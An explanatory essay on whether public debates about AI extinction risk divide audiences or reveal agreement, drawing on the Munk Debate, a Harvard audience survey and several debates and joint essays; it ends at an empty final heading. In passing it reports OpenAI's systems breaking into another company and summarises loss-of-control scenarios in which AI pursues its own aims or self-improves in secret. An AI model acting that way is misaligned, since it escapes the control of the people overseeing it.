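# Whether public debate about AI existential risk polarises audiences or builds common ground

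## What would count as polarising an audience, and what as common ground?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a powerful enough AI would wipe out humanity, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*. The idea reached a wide public only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In September 2026, existential risk became a central question in American politics. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, which President Trump rejected.

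People who disagree about existential risk from AI often argue in front of an audience, and the debate may leave their listeners' views further apart, closer together or much the same. To find out which, researchers need some idea of who is arguing and a definition of division that lets them measure it.

### The camps in 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on deep learning helped launch modern AI, thinks the risk is high. He warns of existential danger if a model surpasses human intelligence and becomes autonomous, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes time to prevent this is running out, as Kaste (2025) reported for NPR. Both point to the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

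*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) reconstructs, step by step, computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's version of the argument from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. He argues that AI systems will keep improving and will eventually modify themselves. To guarantee safety permanently, somebody would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has managed with any complex program. Unlike other failures in computing, extinction would not allow a second attempt. He concludes that permanent control of a superintelligence (an AI more intelligent than people in every domain) is about as feasible as a perpetual motion machine.

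Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for computing with Hinton, thinks the danger is remote. On the same podcast, he argued that AI will become capable gradually and that past breakthroughs have always brought countermeasures. He also said that new methods spread through the industry too quickly for any one actor to keep a decisive lead. He expects each person's own AI assistant to block AI systems built to manipulate people, much as a spam filter blocks junk email.

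Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor also doubt the extinction scenario, for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and expect people and organisations to stay in control. But Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that it is valid to worry about existential threats and to research them. He mainly disagrees with forecasts that the upheaval is months or years away, because he expects it to take decades.

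A third camp puts present harms first. Its concerns include biased facial recognition and hiring software, exploitation of workers, mass surveillance and the power of a few technology companies. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, is a prominent member. Some members regard talk of a hypothetical superintelligence as a distraction from these problems.

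Accelerationists want AI development to go faster. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* notes that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed existential risk among the enemies of progress in a 2023 manifesto. Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* quotes Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complaining early in 2026 that "very well-respected people" had done damage with a "doomer narrative". He thinks such talk scares off the investment that would make AI better.

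The groupings are rough, and some of the labels are insults, such as "doomer", which is mostly used by opponents. People also move between groups. The New York Times lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as "shifted". Altman signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, had softened his position by mid-2025, and said in September 2026 that it might be time to slow down, after OpenAI's own systems had broken into another company. An event changed his position in that case, so when someone's opinion changes after a debate, the debate may not be the cause.

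### Where the camps meet

In a staged debate, two sides argue for and against a resolution. The organisers may hold a vote before and after, and the side that gains more votes wins. The Munk Debate on AI in Toronto in 2023 worked this way. Moderated talks feature the same kinds of people on stage, but without a resolution or a winner. On podcasts, opponents usually appear in separate episodes, so listeners have to compare their arguments themselves. Written exchanges range from social media posts to long essays. Amodei made the case for a slowdown in 3,800 words, and within days other executives and David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, had responded publicly. Joint statements gather signatures from people who may agree on little else. The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work drew thousands of signatures.

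A debate audience hears both cases in one evening, while readers of an open letter see one case and learn who supports it.

Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast and found existential risk to be the most polarised topic. Of 209 conclusions about it, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and only 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments from different speakers, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 26% in the dispute over AI and human relationships. They worry that public disagreements which now rest mainly on forecasts and ideas of cause and effect could become conflicts of identity. However, their data describe podcast guests and don't establish whether listeners divide in the same way.

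### Opinion polarisation, sorting and dislike

*Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine meanings scholars have given the word "polarisation", and notes that it can describe a state or a process. If an audience was already polarised before a debate and is no more so afterwards, the debate has not polarised it.

Opinion polarisation means that opinions on a question move further apart or gather at two extremes. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's opinion is from the average. Averages alone can hide large differences in spread. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, found that Israel and South Korea have almost the same average position on social liberalism, but the standard deviation is 0.78 in Israel and 0.30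 in South Korea.

In a hypothetical debate, ten listeners estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Five say 30% and five say 70%. Each estimate is 20 points from the mean of 50%, so the standard deviation is 20 points. The organisers also hold a vote on whether extinction is more likely than not, and the listeners vote in line with their estimates.

| What happens during the debate | Estimates afterwards | Mean | Standard deviation | Vote |
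|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% and 70% | 50 | 20 | 5 to 5 |
| Everyone rises by 10 points | 40% and 80% | 60 | 20 | 5 to 5 |
| The groups move apart | 10% and 90% | 50 | 40 | 5 to 5 |
| The groups move closer | 45% and 55% | 50 | 5 | 5 to 5 |
| No estimate moves, but the groups come to distrust each other | 30% and 70% | 50 | 20 | 5 to 5 |

When everyone rises by 10 points, the debate has persuaded people without dividing them further. When the groups move to 10% and 90%, the spread doubles but the mean stays the same, so the average alone would show no effect. A vote is even less informative, because it comes out five to five in every row. A vote can also swing when the spread hasn't changed. If all ten listeners had risen by 25 points, to 55% and 95%, the vote would have gone to ten against nil with the spread still at 20. A before-and-after vote therefore shows which side gained,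 but very little about whether the audience became more divided.

An audience split into two camps can have the same standard deviation as one with a large middle and two outliers. If eight listeners are at 50%, one at 5% and one at 95%, the standard deviation is again about 20, as it was for the two camps in the original audience. Researchers therefore test separately for bimodality, meaning two peaks in the distribution. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the rankings of 131 countries on the two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of -0.15.

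"P(doom)", the popular shorthand for a person's estimate of the risk from AI, may cover extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating it. Two listeners who answer 30% and 70% may have different catastrophes in mind. A survey therefore has to specify the outcome, and preferably the date, and ask the same question before and after the debate.

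Partisan sorting is a different change, in which people's opinions come to line up with their party or ideology. The political scientist Morris Fiorina illustrates it in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* with an imaginary electorate of 100 Democrats, 100 Republicans and 100 independents. Of the Democrats, 70 are liberals and 30 are conservatives. Of the Republicans, 70 are conservatives and 30 are liberals. All the independents are moderates. If the conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans switch parties, each party becomes uniform, but the country has as many liberals, moderates and conservatives as before. If instead half the moderates become liberals and half become conservatives, and the independents join the parties, the electorate has polarised even though each party still has a 30% minority.

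The same can happen among the ten listeners. Suppose the five at 30% are three Democrats and two Republicans, and the five at 70% are two Democrats and three Republicans. The party averages are 46% and 54%, a gap of 8 points. If the two Republicans at 30% move to 70% and the two Democrats at 70% move to 30%, the gap grows to 40 points, but the mean, the spread and the vote stay the same. To detect sorting, a researcher must record each person's party and either compare the parties' averages or calculate how well party predicts opinion. Sorting matters because, as Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?*, rival interpretations of AI can turn into political coalitions with their own demands.

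Affective polarisation is growing dislike or distrust of people on the other side, whether or not opinions change. Survey researchers most often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They also ask how well words such as "honest" or "selfish" describe the group, and how much people trust it. In the last row of the table, each half of the audience might have rated the other at 60 before the debate and 30 after it, and no question about extinction would reveal the change. Disputes over AI can get personal. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes public confrontations between researchers who study AI's present harms and researchers who study existential threats, although the two communities share some concerns. Most polls on AI ask for opinions about the technology, which cannot measure this kind of hostility.

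### Three kinds of common ground

Common ground means beliefs or policies that opposing sides both accept, and know that the other accepts. In practice its parts often come separately.

People on opposite sides of the debate may still agree on some facts. Koçak and colleagues read LeCun and Yampolskiy as agreeing about the current state of the technology and regarding extinction as unacceptable, but disagreeing about what comes next. A post titled *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* points out a less expected overlap between accelerationists and people who fear extinction, who both believe AI is advancing extremely fast, while a third group doubts it. The way to measure this kind of common ground is to ask each side the same factual questions and see which answers a majority on both sides gives.

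People may also support the same policy for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, used the legal term "incompletely theorized agreement" for this, and proposed that scholars with near-term and long-term worries about AI cooperate on particular policies and leave their deeper differences alone. A survey testing for such agreement has to ask about specific measures. A question about "regulating AI", for example, would have counted the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon as agreeing in September 2026, when both called for restrictions on AI at the same Washington conference. But Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI.

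Common ground can also include knowing that the other side agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else does. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that everyone knows. Similarly, when both speakers in a public debate endorse a policy, the debate can make their agreement known to both sides.

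Suppose all ten listeners favour testing AI models before release, but each half believes that only one of the five people in the other half does. Both speakers then endorse testing, and each half now believes that all five do. No one's estimate of extinction risk or view on policy has changed. To detect the change, a researcher would have to ask people what they think the other side believes and compare their guesses with the other side's real answers. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, lists perceived polarisation as a separate aspect of polarisation for much the same reason: people can be wrong about how divided they are.

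### Why before and after is not enough

Even with good measures, a change between two surveys does not show that the debate caused it. In September 2026, for example, Coxon resigned, Amodei published the essay on slowing down and the president rebuffed it. Surveying an audience at the start and end of that month, with a debate in between, would have measured the combined effect of the debate and these events.

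A comparison group deals with the problem. The researcher recruits, say, 400 people, randomly assigns half of them to watch the debate, and asks everyone the same questions at the same times. If the viewers' average estimate rises by 10 points and the others' by 8, the best estimate of the debate's effect is 2 points. The same subtraction works for the standard deviation, the gap between parties and the thermometer ratings. Random assignment matters because people who choose to attend a debate on extinction differ from those who don't, and their views might have changed differently anyway. The groups also need to be large, since with ten people in each, a difference of 2 points could easily be luck.

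People who leave early cause a subtler error. If three of the five listeners at 30% go home before the second survey, the average of those who remain is about 59%, so the audience appears 9 points more worried even though nobody changed their mind. Tracking named individuals across both surveys guards against this.

What a study can establish also depends on what its comparison group sees or hears. If the group sees nothing about AI, the study measures the effect of the whole event, including whatever people learned about the subject. Isolating the effect of open disagreement would require a comparison group that hears the same arguments from speakers who are not opposing each other.

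## How did audiences' opinions change at debates on AI and extinction?

### The Munk Debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023, four AI researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark as speaking for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell against it. Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter in favour of a six-month pause. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Mitchell works at the Santa Fe Institute. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal. They then had about 40 minutes of open discussion before closing statements.

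In the opening vote, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The organisers also asked whether people might change their minds during the evening, and 92% said yes. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, thought this could be a record for the series.

The voting page would not load for the closing vote, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, which produced no clear majority. The organisers then collected votes by email. Accounts of the result differ. A figure of 61% to 39% appeared on screen in the debate's last minutes. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a gain of 4 points for the side opposing the motion. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, which implies a final vote of 64% to 36%.

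The official figure is the best one to use, but it is uncertain. We don't know how many people replied to the email. If 500 did, and they were a random sample of the audience, chance alone could have moved the result by about 4 points in either direction. The sample may not have been random, because people who vote by email after a debate may feel more strongly about it than those who don't. The organisers also had to correct a result in 2018. They had announced that Steve Bannon won over part of the audience in a debate on populism, but then said that a technical error had produced that result and that there had been no net change.

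Even at face value, the swing was small for a Munk Debate. Across the 33 debates with a recorded swing between 2008 and November 2026, the median was 6 points and the largest was 28.

### What a three-point swing can hide

Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. That doesn't follow from the vote, because a swing is a net figure and people who switch in opposite directions cancel out.

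If an audience of 100 starts with 67 people for the motion and 33 against, and only three supporters change sides, the final vote is 64 to 36. The final vote is the same if 36 supporters and all 33 opponents change sides. This result is therefore compatible with anything from 3 to 69 people switching, even if the same people vote both times.

The swing also doesn't show that LeCun and Mitchell were more persuasive than their opponents, because about twice as many people began on the other side. Suppose both sides were equally persuasive, and each won over 10% of the people who initially disagreed with them. The motion would lose 6.7 percentage points and gain 3.3, moving the vote from 67–33 to 63.6–36.4, a swing of 3.4 points against the motion.

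If a share *p* of the audience starts in favour and the same fraction *s* of each side switches, support changes by *s*(1 − 2*p*). With *p* at 0.67, the official swing of 3 points requires only about 9% of each side to switch, the 4-point swing about 12%, and the 6-point drop to 61% about 18%. Equal rates of switching can therefore explain any of the reported results.

The format also makes it harder for the side that starts with a majority to win. If Bengio and Tegmark lost 10% of their supporters, they had to win over about 20% of their opponents to keep their share of the vote. LeCun and Mitchell may still have been more persuasive, but we could tell only if the organisers had linked each person's two votes and published how many people moved each way.

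### What the audience was voting on

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agrees with Bengio and Tegmark about the danger, thinks the speakers spent much of the debate talking past each other. They and the moderator kept returning to how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could become dangerous, although the motion specified neither a deadline nor a type of AI. Byrnes agreed with Mitchell that language models were a dead end, but he still put the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years above 50%, and expected the danger to come from another kind of AI.

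By Byrnes's account, the speakers also slid from whether a threat exists to what governments should do about it. An answer to the first question doesn't settle the second. Byrnes himself considered the risk very large but weakly opposed a recently proposed ban on training large models. Mitchell argued in both her opening and closing statements that talk of existential risk draws attention away from misinformation and bias. Somebody could accept this claim about priorities and still vote for the motion.

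LeCun's position caused a different confusion. He argued that engineers would make AI safe, so there was no existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that somebody would make AI safe. Byrnes compares this to fire in a city, where fires rarely spread because of fire departments and building codes. One person may conclude that fire is no threat to the city, and another that it is a serious threat the fire department keeps in check.

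Byrnes and LeCun also disagreed about substance. As Byrnes reads him, LeCun thinks AI will stay safe without activists, new laws or special research, because people behave sensibly. Humanity would also go extinct if everyone jumped off a cliff at once, but nobody campaigns against that because it isn't going to happen. Byrnes doubts that AI is like that, and he identifies a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build a human-level AI that remains subservient, while Byrnes believes the same design would produce an AI that pursues its own interests. If LeCun came to agree with Byrnes, he would also have to give up his argument that good people's AI will stop bad people's AI, because nobody would know how to build an AI that remains subservient to good people.

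Byrnes would start differently with Mitchell, by trying to convince her that nobody can be 99% sure that human-level AI is more than 30 years away, and that a danger can be real before anyone has a tested mathematical model of it.

The vote is hard to interpret because listeners could have opposed the motion for different reasons. LeCun thought superhuman AI was coming and would be docile, while Mitchell thought it was not coming in the foreseeable future. The speakers also explained "existential threat" only partway through, so some listeners may have taken it to mean general trouble from AI when they first voted. Those who then switched sides might have learned what the term meant without changing their beliefs about AI.

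Some motions combine the question of whether AI is dangerous with the question of whether government should act. Susan Schneider, a philosopher, and Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, debated whether AI threatens humanity's survival in a way "that must be actively addressed by government", according to Reason's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*. Somebody who fears extinction but distrusts regulators has to vote against this motion, along with people who see no danger.

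### Votes at other AI debates

Audience opinion swung much more at a New York debate, held years before ChatGPT, on the motion "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence". The debate was about automation and overblown expectations of AI, not extinction. VICE reported that the audience could also vote "undecided".

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| For the motion | 30% | 59% |
| Against | 41% | 30% |
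| Undecided | 29% | 11% |

The sceptics of AI nearly doubled their support, and the magazine's reporter was among those who switched. If everyone who changed their mind had moved towards the sceptics, 18 of the 29 percentage points they gained would have come from undecided people and 11 from opponents.

Because people could vote undecided, the results show roughly how divided the audience was, which yes-or-no votes could not. If a vote for the motion counts as 1, an undecided vote as 0 and a vote against as −1, the average rises from −0.11 to 0.29 and the standard deviation rises slightly, from 0.84 to 0.90. The audience moved towards the sceptics and became a little more divided, because fewer people were undecided. But a debate that ends with a vote encourages people to pick a side, and an undecided listener who does so may hold the new opinion only weakly.

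Online viewers voted the other way, with 57 for the motion and 87 against. That makes it risky to generalise from the people in the room, although 144 online votes are also a small sample.

Before-and-after votes are also easy to manipulate. A supporter of the motion can pose as a convert by voting against it at the start and for it at the end. In an audience of 100, three people doing this would create a swing as large as the one in Toronto. Somebody proposed such tactics to subscribers of an online newsletter before one of the Soho Forum debates, which Gene Epstein runs in New York. In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, Epstein found no real evidence that the proposal had affected the outcome, but called the result "open to question". He regards the voting mainly as a way to add some drama to the evening.

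Other events recorded opinion only once, so it is unclear whether opinions changed. At a University College London debate, about two thirds of the students raised their hands when a speaker asked who thought AI was an existential risk, as the organiser recalls in *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate*. The Oxford Union voted 52 to 17 against the idea that ChatGPT is better than a tutor, according to The Oxford Blue's *ChatGPT vs Your Tutor*.

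At a live extinction debate in Berkeley in June 2026, the host, Liron Shapira, argued that AI will probably doom humanity and took on one challenger after another. As Shapira explains in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, the audience voted on when to replace the challenger. Such votes may show which challengers the audience was losing patience with, but they don't measure anyone's opinion of the risk.

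### The Harvard event of March 2026

A survey at Harvard University provides much better data because it tracked individuals and asked for probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience at a book talk on 11 March 2026 answered. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

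There was no opposing speaker, so Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and may understand human goals better.

Attendees answered questions anonymously on their phones before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. They also asked how confident people were in their answer, and whether reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After the event, they asked how much people had heard or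 read about the subject beforehand.

Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered the first survey, 113 answered the second and 89 answered both. The main results come from those 89 people. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. Some of those 54 may have shifted too, since an estimate can go from 41% to 59% without leaving its range. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, which would have been a swing of 8 points in a yes-or-no vote with the line drawn at 40%.

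People's average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Those whose estimates went up also tended to gain confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about the question. But people could equally have gained confidence from hearing a confident speaker make a case, whether or not the case was right.

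The changes differed a great deal by familiarity with the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One further person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, moved up.

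### A gap that opened during the evening

Before the event, newcomers and experts were about equally worried, and familiarity did not significantly predict a person's estimate of the risk. Afterwards it did, and people with more familiarity tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25). Newcomers' estimates had risen and experts' had not, so the two groups' opinions were further apart than before.

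Although no significant correlation was found beforehand, there may have been a weak one, which a sample of 89 can easily miss. But the changes in people's estimates support the same conclusion. The more familiar people were with the subject, the less their estimates rose, and that correlation was stronger, at −0.38.

The experts' decline is much less certain, because it comes from only two people out of ten. No expert moved up, but that could also be chance. If experts were as likely to move up as people who had read a great deal about the subject, a group of ten would still have nobody moving up about 8% of the time. The evidence is stronger for a difference between people with little or moderate familiarity, who rose by 10 points or more on average, and those with a great deal, who rose by 3.

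Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more from the objections, such as the one about language models learning from human data, because they had thought harder about how AI works. A simpler explanation is that people who knew the subject had already heard most of what Soares said and had no reason to revise their estimates.

Whether the gap counts as polarisation depends on the definition. Opinion polarisation is about the distribution of answers across the whole audience. Kestin and Soares plot the distribution for each familiarity group, but they don't report a standard deviation or test for two peaks, so the overall effect on the spread is unclear.

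The gap between the groups would by itself have added little to the spread of opinion. If every group had started with the same average, the standard deviation had been 25 points, and everyone had then moved by their group's average change, the standard deviation of the whole audience would have risen only to about 25.5 points. Changes within each group matter far more. The event brought the audience closer together if the newcomers who moved up mostly had low initial estimates, but drove it apart if they were mostly people who were already worried. Initial estimates did not significantly predict who moved, which gives no clear support to either possibility.

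The result looks more like sorting, although by familiarity, since the survey didn't ask about political party. The alignment was weak, with a correlation of −0.25, which means that familiarity accounted for about 6% of the variation in how people's estimates ranked. People who worked or studied in academia did not differ significantly from the rest, either before the event or in how much they changed.

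Affective polarisation would have required questions about how people felt towards those who disagreed with them, and there were none.

The share of the audience who agreed that preventing a catastrophe should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. This happened even as newcomers and experts came to disagree more about how likely a catastrophe is. The audience did have some common ground, but most of it existed before Soares spoke, and people who would support very different policies could agree with the statement.

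### How far to trust the Harvard result

The audience was unusually worried about AI before the event. Their median estimate was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers who answered a very similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. The Harvard question included the assumption that companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised the estimates, and AI had advanced a good deal since the 2023 survey. Even so, much of the difference must come from who chooses to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the priority question, 93% of the audience agreed at the start, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. An audience of sceptics might have reacted quite differently.

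The main results leave out about half of those present. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. If none of the 40 changed their estimate, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4 points instead of 6.

The survey had no comparison group. Outside events had hardly any time to change people's minds in a single evening, but the survey cannot separate the effect of Soares's talk from the effect of Kestin's objections.

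Social pressure may explain part of the rise. People had just spent an hour listening to Soares and knew which answer he would have liked. Anonymity reduces the wish to be agreeable but doesn't remove it. The familiarity question has a similar weakness because people answered it only after the event. Someone who found the arguments striking might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

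Soares, who wrote the study with Kestin, was also the advocate on stage, and Kestin was the moderator. Both had reason to hope that the event had made an impression. They disclose the main weaknesses, including the self-selected audience and the single speaker, and they report the experts' decline, which does not help Soares's case. Still, an independent team would have been better placed to choose the questions and interpret the answers.

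Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, so it is unclear whether the change lasted. The study's data give some reason to doubt that it did. If hearing the case for extinction risk permanently raised people's estimates, those who had already read a great deal about it should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, but they did not. The effect may fade, or people who keep reading may find counterarguments that cancel it out. Newcomers may also come to such a talk only if they are already worried, which would hide a lasting effect. If the effect does fade, the gap between newcomers and experts may have closed again within weeks.

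## What do opposing speakers turn out to agree on?

Soares spoke at Harvard without an opponent. When opponents appear together, listeners may also discover that the speakers agree on much, which a vote for or against a motion cannot record.

### A student debate in London

On 20 February 2024, four speakers at University College London (UCL) debated whether AI is an existential threat to humanity. The event page, *AI Safety Debate*, lists Chris Watkins, a professor of computer science at Royal Holloway, and Reuben Adams, a doctoral student in AI at UCL, as arguing that it is. UCL AI Society's *Is AI an Existential Risk to Humanity?* lists their opponents as Jack Stilgoe, a UCL professor who studies science and technology, and Kenneth Cukier of The Economist.

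Charlie Harrison, who organised the debate with the university's effective altruism society, had feared it would be too polarising. In *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate*, posted a month later, he recalls that the opposite happened. The speakers disagreed about loss of control, the scenario in which an AI system pursues its own aims and people cannot stop it. But they broadly agreed that AI could transform society, that misuse is a serious risk, and that regulation and evaluations matter. Evaluations, or "evals", are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do.

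Of the 131 people who registered, 60 to 70 came, about ten times Harrison's usual attendance. Two thirds of them, some 40 to 47 people, raised their hands when asked whether AI was an existential risk. Harrison guesses that fewer than a quarter of the audience had read much about AI safety, so most of those who raised their hands were probably new to the subject.

In conversations afterwards, Harrison found that biological misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, had convinced the audience more than any other danger. This makes the show of hands harder to interpret, because a student who feared an engineered pandemic could raise a hand without believing that AI would ever escape human control. Some of the two thirds may have raised their hands over a danger that all four speakers took seriously, rather than because they sided with Watkins and Adams on the point in dispute.

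When the speakers discussed the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction, Adams replied that people worried about ethics and people worried about safety could find common ground in evaluations. The same duty to test a model before release could cover both whether it discriminates between job applicants and whether it helps to make weapons. Harrison writes that this seemed to surprise Stilgoe, and wonders whether echo chambers on Twitter were the reason. If Harrison read Stilgoe correctly, the two camps already wanted some of the same things, but one of them hadn't realised it.

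All this is one organiser's recollection, and Harrison had reason to hope the evening had gone well. Stilgoe's surprise is Harrison's impression. Nobody asked the students whether they had noticed the agreement or thought differently of the other side because of it. Harrison also cautions that the speakers might not have agreed if the people arguing against existential risk had been accelerationists.

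### A forecaster and a sceptic

Undark's podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (November 2024) provides a fuller record because it has a transcript. It brought together Arvind Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI that year after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. The hosts, Brooke Borel and Anna Rothschild, wanted them to look for common ground.

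Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagreed greatly about when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which both defined as AI that can do any economically valuable task. Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 50%. Narayanan put the chance by about 2030 at no more than 1%, and found one in a million easier to believe than 50%.

Narayanan suspected that he and Kokotajlo would agree more easily on policy than on forecasts. Kokotajlo called this a bold claim, given how differently they saw the technology, but offered to try. He proposed laws that would force companies to keep the public and the government informed about their progress, so that people could respond before AGI arrived. Narayanan strongly supported transparency because it would also help against the dangers he was concerned about.

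Kokotajlo also moved somewhat towards Narayanan's position. When Narayanan said that anyone relying on alignment for safety had already lost, Kokotajlo liked the point and wondered whether two years at OpenAI had lowered his standards.

Narayanan and Kokotajlo both said they had agreed more than they expected. Narayanan admitted he had been "a little jittery" about Kokotajlo's 70% estimate of catastrophe, and Kokotajlo suggested meeting again. They seem to have ended up liking each other more, whether or not their opinions changed.

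The hosts are the only listeners whose reactions we know. Rothschild ended up slightly more frightened of AI, but felt better for hearing the two agree and more able to take a view on policy. Borel, who had been more worried at the start, felt a little better. The 70% had shocked Rothschild because she had assumed that a high estimate would be about 20%. That figure covered catastrophes of any kind, while Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 20%. The reactions of two journalists on their own programme tell us little about audiences in general, but Rothschild's shows that a listener can become both more worried and more hopeful.

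### The joint essay of November 2025

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. Readers came to treat the two as rival accounts of the future.

In July, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier.

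Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended the workshop. They spent it looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two sides agreed on, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

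Much of the essay depends on the term "strong AGI", which the six writers use for AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. The first five of their eleven points are mostly forecasts, and the other six concern policy.

| What both sides accept | Where they still differ |
|---|---|
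| **Forecasts** | |
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | The *AI 2027* team thinks this may stop being true somewhat before strong AGI arrives |
| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Narayanan and Kapoor think building it requires slow feedback from the real world; the *AI 2027* team thinks automated research could get there quickly |
| 3. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | How much high scores reveal about real work |
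| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | The *AI 2027* team expects a fix for such failures probably within ten years; Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| **Policies** | |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the only defence | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
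| 7. Current AI must not control critical systems | The *AI 2027* team might hand over some control after rigorous proof of safety |
| 8. Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial | None stated |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI development | None stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| 11. A secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be dangerous | Whether rapid self-improvement is likely |

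Even where the table shows no disagreement, people could disagree over details. The essay calls for requiring developers to disclose their safety measures. Toner and colleagues report that people at the workshop generally supported more transparency but disagreed about whether to make it mandatory, and about what companies should publish or tell only the government. Some participants with government experience valued the information that companies already share informally. Strict legal duties could give companies' lawyers more say over what they disclose, making companies more guarded.

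### Why the main dispute survives

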